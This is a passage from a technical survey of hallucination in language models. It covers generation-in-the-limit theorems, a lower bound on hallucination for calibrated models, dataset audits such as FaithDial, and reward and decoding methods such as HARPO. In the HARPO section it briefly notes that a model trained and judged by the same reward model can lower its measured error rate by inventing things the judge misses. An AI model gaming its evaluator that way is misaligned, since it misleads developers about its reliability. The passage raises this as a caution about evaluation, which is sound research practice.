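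The same example shows why the two requirements conflict, most simply in the version with an adversary. Suppose a generator eventually met both for every target. The adversary starts by showing only powers of two, as if the target were $L_1$. At some point the generator's support must consist of exactly the unseen powers of two. The adversary then shows 3 and continues as if the target were $L_3$, until the support matches again. It does the same with 5, 6, 7, 9 and so on. Continuing forever, the adversary shows every positive integer, so the target was $L_\infty$ all along. But the generator's support has excluded almost all integers infinitely many times, so the generator never settles on $L_\infty$ and lacks breadth, contrary to the assumption.

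Other work ruled out some possible ways to avoid the trade-off. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) dropped the restriction to a class of generators and required something slightly weaker than breadth. After some finite time, the generator should be able to run without further examples, and its outputs together with the examples already seen should cover all of $K$. They found a list of regular languages for which no generator can do this while remaining valid. They also determined exactly which lists allow it, as did Kalavasis and colleagues in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024).

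Small relaxations don't help much either. Kalavasis and colleagues tried letting the generator miss any finite number of valid strings, and also tried allowing both errors and omissions as long as the generator's support stayed closer to the target than to any other candidate. Both goals remain impossible for the same lists and the same class of generators, at least if the support must eventually stop changing.

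### Negative examples

The impossibility depends on the learner seeing only valid strings. If it also sees invalid strings, labelled as such, it can achieve validity and breadth together for every list. It can do so with a method of Gold's, always using the first candidate on the list that fits every label so far.

In the integer example, the list could start with $L_\infty$, followed by $L_1$, $L_2$ and so on. If the target is $L_7$, the label "9 is invalid" rules out $L_\infty$, which no number of valid examples could do. The labels that mark 3, 5, 6 and 7 as valid rule out $L_1$ to $L_6$, so the learner settles on $L_7$ and can safely output anything in it. If the target is $L_\infty$, no label ever rules it out.

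Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, because a rating that marks a reply as false is a negative example. The argument seems right about what text alone leaves out, but it gives only a weak guarantee, because the proof assumes that the learner eventually receives a correct label for every possible string. Human raters judge a tiny fraction of possible replies, and they miss some false ones.

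### How much breadth is possible without lasting errors

Complete breadth is a lot to ask, so Kleinberg and Wei (2025) asked in *Density Measures for Language Generation* how large a share of the target a valid generator can cover. They put the strings of $K$ in a fixed order $k_1, k_2, k_3, \dots$ and let $O$ be the set of valid strings that the generator ever outputs. The lower density of $O$ in $K$ is

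$$\liminf_{N \to \infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1, \dots, k_N\}|}{N}$$

This is roughly the largest share of $K$ that the generator is sure to cover in every sufficiently long initial stretch. Powers of two have density zero among the positive integers, since there are only 20 of them up to a million and 30 up to a billion.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can end up with a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei designed one that eventually stops making errors and always has a lower density of at least 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised this to 1/2 for every list, the best possible. This limit comes from the rules of the game, because the generator gets no credit for strings that the adversary shows first. Even if the generator knows the target language, the adversary can always take the first string still available and so claim half of the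 language's strings.

In the integer example, a simple rule reaches this ceiling. Whenever the adversary shows a new number that is not a power of two, the generator outputs the smallest number that neither player has used. Otherwise it outputs the smallest unused power of two. If the target is $L_\infty$, every output is valid and the generator covers about half of all integers. If the target is $L_7$, the adversary can show only four numbers that are not powers of two (3, 5, 6 and 7), so the generator makes at most four errors. The generator gains breadth by risking errors, but it makes only finitely many.

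These results greatly weaken the case for an unavoidable trade-off. Even if the adversary shows only a part of the target with lower density $\alpha$, the generator can still reach a density of $\alpha/2$. But no single limit on the number of errors holds for all targets, and the generator cannot detect when its errors have ended.

Density is also an average, so a generator could cover half of a ranked list of statements and still omit a whole topic or style. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore introduces a measure of local breadth, which requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region of the target. The conflict returns under this measure, since for some lists any generator that eventually stops making errors must have a local density of zero.

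Kleinberg and Wei (2026) show in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that if the strings lie along a line, the best possible local density can be any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the target, and a single generator can achieve the best value for every target. If the strings lie in a space of two or more dimensions, as they do when a model maps texts to vectors, there may be no generator that is best for every target. Covering one target as well as possible may mean covering another less well, so the designer has to decide which targets matter most. Local breadth is probably closer to what users notice, since a chatbot that avoids a topic seems limited however varied it is elsewhere.

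### Breadth by a deadline

Kleinberg and Wei's density result gives the generator credit for a string no matter how late it appears. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) added deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. The order of the strings now expresses a preference, for instance for simpler or more plausible statements, and the $i$-th string of the target counts only if the generator outputs it by step $D(i)$. They proved three main theorems about the lower density of outputs that meet their deadlines:

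- For some lists, every generator that eventually stops hallucinating has a timely density of zero, however generous the deadlines.
- For some lists, the timely density is still zero if the generator may keep hallucinating at a rate that falls to zero but the deadlines grow only in proportion to $i$, as with $D(i) = 100i$.
- If the deadlines grow faster than that, as with $D(i) = i^2$, a generator can achieve a timely density of 1/2 for every list, with a hallucination rate that falls to zero.

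One of their examples of a troublesome list is nearly the same as the integers and powers of two. Suppose the adversary has shown all the numbers up to 1,000 and then shows only powers of two for a long time. The target may be $L_{1000}$, so a generator that makes only finitely many errors must eventually stop guessing numbers such as 1,001. The adversary shows 1,001 only after the deadlines for, say, the first billion integers have passed. By repeating this at ever larger numbers, the adversary makes the generator miss nearly all its deadlines again and again.

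As a remedy, Ganju and colleagues designed a generator that mostly follows Kleinberg and Wei's method but keeps guessing with a small, shrinking probability. To guess, it picks a candidate at random from a slowly growing part of the list and outputs that candidate's first unused string. Once that part includes the target, enough guesses are valid to meet the deadlines. Many of the other guesses are hallucinations.

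Ganju and colleagues also calculated how fast the hallucination rate can fall. Let $D^{-1}(t)$ be roughly the number of deadlines that have passed by step $t$. If the rate shrinks faster than $D^{-1}(t)/t$, the timely density drops to zero for some lists. With $D(i) = i^2$, about 100 deadlines have passed by step 10,000, so the ratio is 1%. By step 1,000,000, about 1,000 have passed, and the ratio is 0.1%. These percentages aren't predictions, because the theorem concerns only the speed of the decline. They illustrate how the share of errors can approach zero while the total number keeps growing.

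Ganju and colleagues conclude that hallucination is necessary for breadth and not just a flaw in the generator. This is correct within the game, but the necessary share of errors falls towards zero, so the result gives no reason to expect a mature system to hallucinate often. The impossibility also depends on requiring good coverage at every stage. They show that if high coverage only has to recur infinitely often, a generator can reach coverage of 1/2 and eventually stop hallucinating, even with the very tight deadline $D(i) = i$.

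### A minimum rate for calibrated models

None of these theorems gives a number for how often a model will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived such a number for a particular kind of fact and model in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

The facts are arbitrary, so no rule would let anyone infer them. An example is what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. The model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. If it produces each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, each makes up, on average, one in a million of the statements in real text. Calibration is a natural result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

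Some of the facts in any new text will not have appeared in the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements, as a group, the same total probability they have in real text. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. For facts such as what someone ate for lunch, far more possible statements are false than true, so nearly all of this probability goes to false ones.

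The share of unseen facts is not directly observable, but statisticians have a standard way to estimate it, the Good–Turing estimate. It equals the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents. (Kalai and Vempala assume at most one such fact per document.) If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of hallucinations among the facts that a model states is then at least:

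"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" proves that, under certain assumptions, a model's hallucination rate is with high probability at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration, minus 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, minus 7 divided by the square root of the number of training documents.

Suppose the training data contain a million documents about lunches, half of them describe a lunch that no other document mentions, and possible false reports outnumber true ones by a million to one. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum hallucination rate is $0.5 - 0 - 0.0003 - 0.007$, or about 49%. If the model's miscalibration is 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the minimum falls to about 19%.

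A model can thus avoid hallucinating by being miscalibrated. If it only repeats facts from its training data, it makes no errors of this kind, but it gives unseen facts no probability, so its miscalibration is at least as large as the true combined probability of those facts. It is also narrow, because it never states a new fact. In this respect the bound resembles the theorems about breadth, though it concerns how often errors occur and not just whether they can.

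*Innovation* (2026) draws two conclusions from the bound: a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate whenever the share of unseen facts exceeds a small error term, and its hallucination rate will roughly equal that share. Both conclusions assume that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest. Kalai and Vempala note that people with predictable eating habits would break this assumption, since a model could learn the habits and guess correctly more often.

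The bound also does not apply to facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic, and it gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala put the titles of books and articles in this second group. Models were nonetheless notorious for inventing titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause. The Flash's first appearance in October 1956 probably belongs in this group too, since many websites mention it.

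Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Developers already use post-training to reduce it, though this makes models less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### What the theorems mean for a chatbot

The breadth theorems use a standard of validity that almost no real chatbot could meet. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples without truncation can in principle output any string, including every false one. Under Kalavasis and colleagues' definition, a chatbot that hallucinates once in a billion replies fails just as one that hallucinates in half of them does. Kalai and Vempala point out that the possibility of an error is trivial for such models and that the important question is how often errors occur.

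The formal definition of breadth is just as extreme, since it requires a chatbot to be able to produce every true statement. Users need only several good replies to choose among, or replies that don't all sound alike. A chatbot could have far more variety than current ones and still fall infinitely short of formal breadth. Whether chatbots in use have lost variety is a separate, empirical question.

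The theorems also depend on the language being infinite. A chatbot with a maximum reply length has a finite number of possible replies, and Gold showed that finite languages are identifiable, because the learner only has to wait until every string has appeared. This doesn't help in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{80}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and no training set will ever contain all the valid ones. Still, the limit on reply length means that the theorems apply to real chatbots only by analogy. They show that valid examples alone never rule out an overly broad idea of what is valid, but they don't measure how much this difficulty matters at any realistic amount of data.

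Another problem is that the game counts two phrasings of the same fact as different strings, so a generator gains breadth from paraphrases just as it does from new information. The theorems on breadth therefore don't separate variety of wording from variety of content. Kalai and Vempala's bound does, because it concerns the facts in a text however the model phrases them. It doesn't limit how much a model can vary its wording.

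Unlike the basic game, a conversation has a context. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their result to the case where the adversary supplies a prompt that the generator must complete, and Kalavasis and colleagues expect most of their results to hold with prompts too. Kalai and Vempala's basic model generates text without a prompt, so its minimum hallucination rate is an average over everything the model would generate. In a conversation, the rate depends on what users ask. Facts that occur only once in the training data will be rare in answers about famous comic books but may make up nearly all of an answer about a local council meeting.

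Users also let a chatbot abstain, an option that doesn't fit naturally in a game where the generator must keep producing new valid strings. Kalai and Vempala mention that a model trained to predict text will seldom break off a sentence to admit that it has no idea, because writers seldom do. This tendency would exist even without scoring rules that penalize abstention, but it comes from imitating text and is not mathematically necessary.

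The theorems are least useful for explaining hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model should contradict or go beyond a source text it has been given, because a system that can check replies against the source can discard unsupported ones. This check supplies the negative examples that the learner lacks in the basic game. Neither the breadth theorems nor the bound for calibrated models explains why GPT-2 still hallucinated in the audit by Dziri and colleagues, even though it had relevant facts in its input.

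## The view that training data and rewards cause the conflict

Some researchers think training causes the hallucinations that the theorems don't explain. They argue that a model trained on embellished replies will learn to embellish, and that rewarding only lively writing doesn't encourage accuracy. If they are right, developers can ease the conflict between diversity and consistency by improving the data and rewards.

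### Hallucinations in the training conversations

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, audited three datasets of knowledge-grounded dialogue: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (conversations about films) and TopicalChat. Two linguists compared 200 human replies from each dataset with the source text that the writer had seen, and sorted them into five categories:

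- **Entailment:** the source supports everything in the reply.
- **Hallucination:** the source doesn't support the reply, even if it is true. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences count as hallucinations.
- **Partial hallucination:** the source supports only part of the reply.
- **Generic:** the reply is vague and states no facts, as in "Sounds good".
- **Uncooperative:** the source supports the reply, but the reply is misleading or doesn't fit the conversation.

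In Wizard of Wikipedia, 19.7% of the replies were full hallucinations and 42.3% were partial ones, for a total of 62.0%. Only 24.1% were both faithful and cooperative. The totals for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat were similar, at 66.5% and 63.9%, but most of the hallucinations in those datasets were full ones. Non-expert annotators who checked 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies judged 74.4% to be full or partial hallucinations.

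These percentages measure faithfulness, so they don't mean most of the replies were false. In all three datasets, more than half of the hallucinations were personal disclosures, and some of the others were probably true facts that the writers knew. But even a true disclosure can become false when a chatbot repeats it. In one Wizard of Wikipedia conversation, someone who is terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The source only defines surfing, but the wizard answers, "I absolutely love to surf". That may have been true of the crowdworker, but a chatbot that learns to give the same answer is making it up.

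The crowdworkers had good reason to write this way. Dinan and colleagues asked each wizard for engaging replies and told them to imagine that they had just met a curious person and were eager to discuss a topic. According to Dziri and colleagues, crowdworkers had little incentive to stay faithful to the source text. The length of that text may also matter, since full hallucinations were much more common in CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, where the typical source text has 215 and 300 words respectively, than in Wizard of Wikipedia, where it has 27.

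### How far models amplified the problem

The audit also covered models trained on these datasets. The same linguists judged 200 replies per dataset from GPT-2 and from DoHA, a model that processes the source and the conversation separately. The table gives the share of replies with a full or partial hallucination.

| Replies by | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
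| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |

GPT-2's hallucination rate was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than that of the people whose replies it was trained on. When people hallucinated on Wizard of Wikipedia, they usually added something of their own to a fact from the source, whereas GPT-2 usually left out the fact. Partial hallucinations made up 42.3% of the human replies and 15.2% of GPT-2's, while full hallucinations made up 19.7% and 66.0%.

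The size of the amplification is uncertain. If the non-experts' figure of 74.4% for the human replies is closer to the truth, GPT-2 added only about 7 points. However, the non-experts may have judged more strictly than the linguists. DoHA's increase on Wizard of Wikipedia is small enough to be due to chance.

Any amplification means the data can't be the whole explanation. Dziri and colleagues suggest several other causes but did not test them. One is random sampling, which they used for all the models. Another is standard training, which requires a model to give high probability to every human reply, including bad ones.

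### FaithDial: the same conversations with the inventions removed

If bad examples cause hallucination, a model that learns from corrected examples should hallucinate less. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *FAITHDIAL* by having crowdworkers edit 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. The crowdworkers replaced whatever the source didn't support with supported content in their own words, and automatic checks stopped them from copying. They also added content to generic replies. The wizard now had to speak as a bot and, if the source didn't answer a question, admit not knowing and then offer something relevant from the source.

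In the edited surfing conversation, the wizard explains that a virtual bot can't surf, sympathises about the sharks, and describes how surfers ride a wave towards the shore. The editors changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's lines, mostly because those lines no longer made sense after the edits. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset. The instructions given to crowdworkers therefore strongly affect how faithful the replies are.

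The edited replies also served more varied purposes. Almost all the faithful replies in the original dataset only stated facts, while many in FaithDial also asked a question, acknowledged the previous turn, or gave an opinion that the source supported.

Dziri and colleagues then trained Google's T5 language model on each dataset. Three annotators rated 200 replies from each trained model, using a scale of 1 to 4 for the last three columns.

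| Training of T5 | Hallucinated | Cooperative | In its own words | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| FaithDial, contrastive | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

Hallucination fell by more than half and the replies became more engaging, although FaithDial is only about a third the size of the original dataset. This is good evidence that much of the conflict came from the data. However, the annotators rated engagement only for faithful replies, so a made-up story about surfing at a hidden cove could not raise the first model's score, even though it may be very engaging. The comparison therefore shows that faithful replies became more engaging, but not that users would find the new chatbot more engaging overall.

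The improvement also depended on the kind of conversation. On TopicalChat, the FaithDial model hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for a T5 model trained on TopicalChat, but it scored lower for engagement (2.20 against 2.56). On CMU-DoG, it hallucinated less and scored higher for engagement.

The last row of the table adds a contrastive objective, which trains the model to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones. The model represents the context (the conversation and the source) as a vector $c$ and each candidate reply as a vector $x$. The dot product $c^\top x$ measures how well they match. If $x^+$ is the faithful reply, the training minimises

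$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(c^\top x^+)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(c^\top x')}$$

where the sum covers the faithful reply and up to eight hallucinated ones. Suppose that the reply giving the Flash's debut as October 1956 has a dot product of 2, and three replies with wrong months have 1 each. The faithful reply's share is then $e^2/(e^2+3e)$, or 0.48, and the loss is 0.74. If training raises the first dot product to 4 and lowers the others to 0, the share rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

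Some of the hallucinated replies came from the unedited conversations. The researchers produced others by swapping names or verbs in the source text and having a model trained on the original dataset reply to the altered version. The contrastive objective thus supplies the negative examples that ordinary training text lacks.

Models trained on FaithDial also learned to abstain. On 200 questions that the source didn't answer, the contrastive model responded appropriately to 83.2%. A T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia did so for 33.3%, even though its training discarded examples that looked like errors.

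An automatic critic flagged only 1.4% of the contrastive model's replies as unfaithful, while human annotators found hallucinations in 19.9%. The critic was trained on FaithDial's edited replies as examples of faithfulness, so its low figure may partly reflect how closely the model's replies matched their style.

### Faithful models tend to copy

Other researchers kept the original data and changed how models learned from it. In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) considered training only on well-supported replies. This would have meant discarding most of the data, because 44% of the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were in the first person and an automatic classifier judged that the source entailed only 23%.

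They used control tokens instead, labels at the start of the input that describe the kind of reply that follows. One label records whether the reply uses words such as "I". Another records whether the classifier finds it entailed by the source, and a third gives the share of its words that also occur in the source, as high, medium or low. During training, the labels describe the actual human reply, so the model learns what each kind looks like. When the chatbot is in use, the labels always specify an impersonal, entailed reply with high overlap.

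With these labels, the classifier judged 89.0% of T5's replies on seen topics to be entailed, up from 45.1%. Human ratings of faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.66 to 4.64, while relevance to the conversation dropped slightly, from 4.84 to 4.66. In one example of how relevance can drop, a speaker with no sense of balance marvels at someone who rides a unicycle. Ordinary GPT-2 produces a sympathetic reply, but GPT-2 with control tokens repeats from its source that people also use unicycles for activities like mountain biking.

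The audit found the same problem on a larger scale. On Wizard of Wikipedia, control tokens reduced GPT-2's hallucinated replies from 81.2% to 36.0%, but uncooperative replies rose from 3.6% to 42.0%. Most of the uncooperative replies copied large parts of the source, sometimes all of it. This is to be expected, because one of the tokens is meant to increase overlap with the source.

Copying also increases with methods that never ask for overlap. Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a reply $y$, given the conversation $x$ and the source $k$, into two parts:

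$$p(y \mid x, k) \propto p(k \mid y, x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

A separate model estimates each part. The second term measures how natural the reply is in the conversation, ignoring the source. The first, the channel model, measures how well one could reconstruct the source from the reply. The system generates candidate replies and ranks them by

$$p(k \mid y, x)^{\lambda_1}\, p(y \mid x)^{\lambda_2}$$

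where the two exponents set the relative weight of faithfulness and fluency. The rule resembles the one that Li and colleagues used against generic replies, which rewards a reply for pointing back to the user's message. "November 1956" points back to a question about the Flash's debut just as well as "October 1956" does. But only October fits the source, so reconstructing the source favours the right month.

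However, the source is easiest to reconstruct from a reply that copies it exactly. Daheim and colleagues raised $\lambda_1$ from 0 to 1 on PersonaChat, a dataset in which the source is a short description of the chatbot's persona. A measure of factual consistency rose from 0.34 to 0.43, and the share of each reply that matched the source's words in the same order rose from 0.33 to 0.38. The replies also became less predictable to a separate dialogue model, which suggests that they were less natural. A model with control tokens was much more consistent, at 0.64, but its copied share was 0.66, compared with 0.25 for human replies.

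### Elastic Weight Removal

The method in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* addresses both faults by editing the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It has five steps:

1. Train a model on the whole dialogue dataset. Call its parameters $\theta_0$.
2. Train a copy further on hallucinated replies only. This "anti-expert" has parameters $\theta_{AE}$, and the difference $\tau_1 = \theta_{AE} - \theta_0$ records what changed when the model learned to hallucinate.
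3. Train another copy on replies that use the source's vocabulary but copy only short passages. The difference $\tau_2$ between this "expert" and the first model records what changed when the model learned to paraphrase.
4. Estimate how much each parameter matters to each of the three, using its Fisher information $f$. This is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the replies, and it is large if a small change in the parameter would change the model's output a lot.
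5. Subtract the first difference and add the second, weighting every parameter by its importance:

$$\theta' = \frac{\lambda_0 f_0 \theta_0 - \lambda_1 f_1 \tau_1 + \lambda_2 f_2 \tau_2}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2}$$

The three $\lambda$ values set how strongly each part counts, and all operations apply to each parameter separately. Without the paraphrasing expert, the formula simplifies to

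$$\theta' = \theta_0 - w\,\theta_{AE}, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda_1 f_1}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_1}$$

With equal $\lambda$ values, a parameter that matters 99 times as much to ordinary dialogue as to hallucination has a $w$ of 0.01 and hardly changes, while one that matters equally to both has a $w$ of 0.5. An older method, task arithmetic, subtracts the same multiple of $\tau_1$ for every parameter.

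For Wizard of Wikipedia, the hallucinated examples came from FaithDial's annotations. Other datasets had no such labels, but pairing each reply with a random, irrelevant source worked about as well.

When the method only removed hallucination, it lowered the critic score of the smaller Flan-T5 model (250 million parameters) on Wizard of Wikipedia from 24.3 to 18.1, but raised density, the measure of copying, from 12.4 to 13.5. Task arithmetic lowered the critic score to 19.4 and density to 11.1. In the larger model (780 million parameters), the two methods had nearly the same critic score. The importance weights therefore did little for this score, although they helped more on some other measures.

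Adding the paraphrasing expert gave a range of settings in which the model both hallucinated less and copied less than before. Three annotators also rated 218 replies, here for Wizard of Wikipedia:

| Method | Supported by source | Cooperative (1–3) | Paraphrased (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 alone | 72.3% | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Elastic Weight Removal with paraphrasing expert | 75.1% | 1.62 | 1.25 |
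| Control tokens | 85.5% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Control tokens plus Elastic Weight Removal | 96.8% | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| Quark (reward-based training) | 93.1% | 1.51 | 1.05 |

Only the version with the paraphrasing expert improved both support and paraphrasing, but its 2.8-point gain in support was not statistically significant. The methods that made replies much more faithful also increased copying and made the replies less cooperative. On DSTC9, a dataset of customer-service conversations, even the version with the expert paraphrased less than the original model.

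These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards and learned to converse mainly from one small dataset. FaithDial is the strongest evidence from that period that better examples can improve both faithfulness and conversation. For current models, which undergo extensive post-training, rewards matter at least as much as examples.

### HARPO: paying for good writing only when it is faithful

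In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen models with rewards for both faithfulness and writing quality. Their method consists of a reward model that judges replies, a gate that combines its judgements, and a schedule for the training data.

The reward model is Qwen3-4B, a language model, with further training in two tasks. In the first, it judges whether a reply contains anything its source doesn't support and marks the unsupported passages. It receives 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 1 for the right format with the wrong judgment, and 1 plus a span-F1 score if both are right. Span-F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the marked passages overlap with those that human annotators marked. In the second task, the model picks the better of two pieces of writing and receives 0, 1 or 2 under similar rules.

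On a human-labeled test set, the finished reward model caught 71.6% of the hallucinated replies, and 85.9% of the replies it flagged were hallucinated.

The second stage trains the chatbot. For each prompt, the model being trained writes a group of replies, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more probable and the others less so. If $\hat{S}$ is the set of passages that the reward model marks as unsupported in a reply $y$, the faithfulness reward is

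$$R_{\text{hallu}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{S} \text{ is empty} \\ -|\hat{S}|/|y| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a reply with a tenth of its text marked gets −0.1. The writing reward $R_{\text{creat}}$ comes from comparing the reply with a reference answer. The gate adds it only if the reward model has marked nothing:

$$R = R_{\text{hallu}} + \mathbb{1}[\hat{S} = \emptyset]\, R_{\text{creat}}$$

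The usual alternative is to average the two rewards. The table compares the two rules for four imaginary replies, assuming the writing reward runs from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Writing reward | Text marked | Gated reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively and clean | 0.9 | none | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Dull and clean | 0.2 | none | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Lively with an invention | 0.9 | 10% | −0.1 | 0.40 |
| Dull with an invention | 0.2 | 10% | −0.1 | 0.05 |

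Both rules rank replies without inventions first. They differ when every reply in a group contains an invention, which may happen with a hard prompt. In such a group, averaging mainly trains the model to write its inventions well. Under the gate, good writing adds nothing to the score of these replies, and a reply can score higher only if less of its text is marked as invented.

The data schedule begins with creative writing and gradually moves to summaries and questions that come with source texts. At step $t$ of $T$, the share of creative-writing prompts is

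$$r(t) = 0.9\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right) + 0.05$$

This gives 95% at the start, 69% halfway through and 5% at the end. The remaining 5% is meant to keep the model from losing its ability to write.

Yu and colleagues measured hallucination on summaries of 831 documents and on MultiHopRAG, a set of 2,556 questions whose answers draw on several documents. Creative writing and general ability have separate scores from the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2.0. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

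| Training | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers (MultiHopRAG) | Creative writing | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

The rows with a single reward support the view that rewards cause much of the conflict. Rewarding only good writing more than tripled hallucination in summaries, while rewarding only faithfulness nearly halved the creative-writing score. Length was part of the difference, as replies grew steadily longer under the writing reward and quickly became short and cautious under the faithfulness reward.

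HARPO improved on the original model in every column, as it did for the other four Qwen models in the study, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Its advantage over simple averaging is less clear. Averaging did slightly better on MultiHopRAG and creative writing, though the gap on MultiHopRAG was about three answers out of 2,556. HARPO was well ahead on summaries and general ability.

The schedule seems to matter at least as much as the gate. When training used the gate with a fixed mixture of data, 4.09% of summaries contained hallucinations, no better than with averaged rewards. Reversing the schedule to end with creative writing raised the writing score to 34.30, but it also raised hallucination in summaries to 9.64%, above the original model's rate. The trade-off therefore persists within HARPO, and the kind of task that comes last strongly influences the balance between writing quality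 and hallucination.

The hallucination rates are less reliable than they look because the same reward model trained the chatbot and judged the results. A chatbot trained this way can learn to lower its measured rate by inventing less or by inventing things the judge misses. FaithDial's critic, which also judged models trained on its own kind of data, detected far fewer hallucinations than people did. The writing score has a similar weakness, since the reward model learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard-v2.0 too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the shared-judge problem. They also ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

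Another experiment suggests that rewards may change the model itself less than the overall result implies. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses a model's internal features to reward it for retracting or correcting its hallucinations. Together with choosing the best of 32 candidates, this reduced hallucination by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model hallucinating less in the first place. Another 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text as the model continued writing, and 13 came from the corrections resolving hallucinations.

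HARPO's tasks were also not conversations. The study measured faithfulness on summaries and answers, and writing quality on separate prompts, so it shows that one model can do well at both kinds of task. It doesn't show that a single reply can be both lively and faithful, as the crowdworkers' replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were supposed to be. A high writing score also doesn't mean varied writing, because a model could earn it by writing much the same story every time.

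## The view that better word-by-word selection can give both

Researchers who work on decoding change how the chatbot picks each word, without changing its training data or rewards. In the Flash example, using a single temperature for the whole reply made the choice of both opening and month more random. A decoding method could make replies both more varied and more accurate if it let the phrasing vary but kept the model to its source wherever a fact came up. It is hard to tell, partway through a reply, whether the next word is a matter of phrasing or of fact.

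### Less randomness later in the sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, used a word's position in its sentence as a clue. A sentence can start in almost any direction without being false, but each further word narrows down what can truthfully follow. Their example is the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", in which nothing is wrong until the last few words. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the top-p threshold as the sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

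$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\ p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $p$ is the starting threshold, $\lambda$ sets how fast it falls, and $\omega$ is a floor that keeps the method from turning into greedy decoding. The threshold returns to $p$ at the start of each new sentence.

With $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the threshold is 0.90 for the first token and 0.59 for the fifth. In "He first appeared in October", the month is the fifth word. If each word is one token and October has a probability of 0.60, October alone reaches the threshold, so the chatbot always gives the right month. Ordinary nucleus sampling at 0.9 would keep three months. But position is only a rough guide to where the facts are. The sentence could just as well begin with "In October", which makes the month the second word. The threshold is then 0.81, and three months are again possible, with a 0.65 probability of choosing October.

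Lee and colleagues tested the method by having a model with 1.3 billion parameters continue sentences without any source text. They counted how many of the names in each continuation were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. They measured variety as the share of distinct four-word sequences among ten continuations of the same sentence.

| Decoding | Unsupported names | Variety |
|---|---|---|
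| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 |

The version with the lower floor made only slightly more errors than greedy decoding and was far more varied. It also made fewer errors at any given level of variety than lowering $p$ for the whole text. Lee and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between factuality and diversity remains.

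### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Knowledge-grounded dialogue offers a better clue than position. At each step, a developer can run the model with and without the source text in its input and compare the two predictions. If they differ, the next word probably depends on a fact from the source. If they agree, the source probably has no bearing on the next word, or the model had already learned the fact. The comparison helps separate flexibility in phrasing from uncertainty about a fact, which nucleus sampling can't do.

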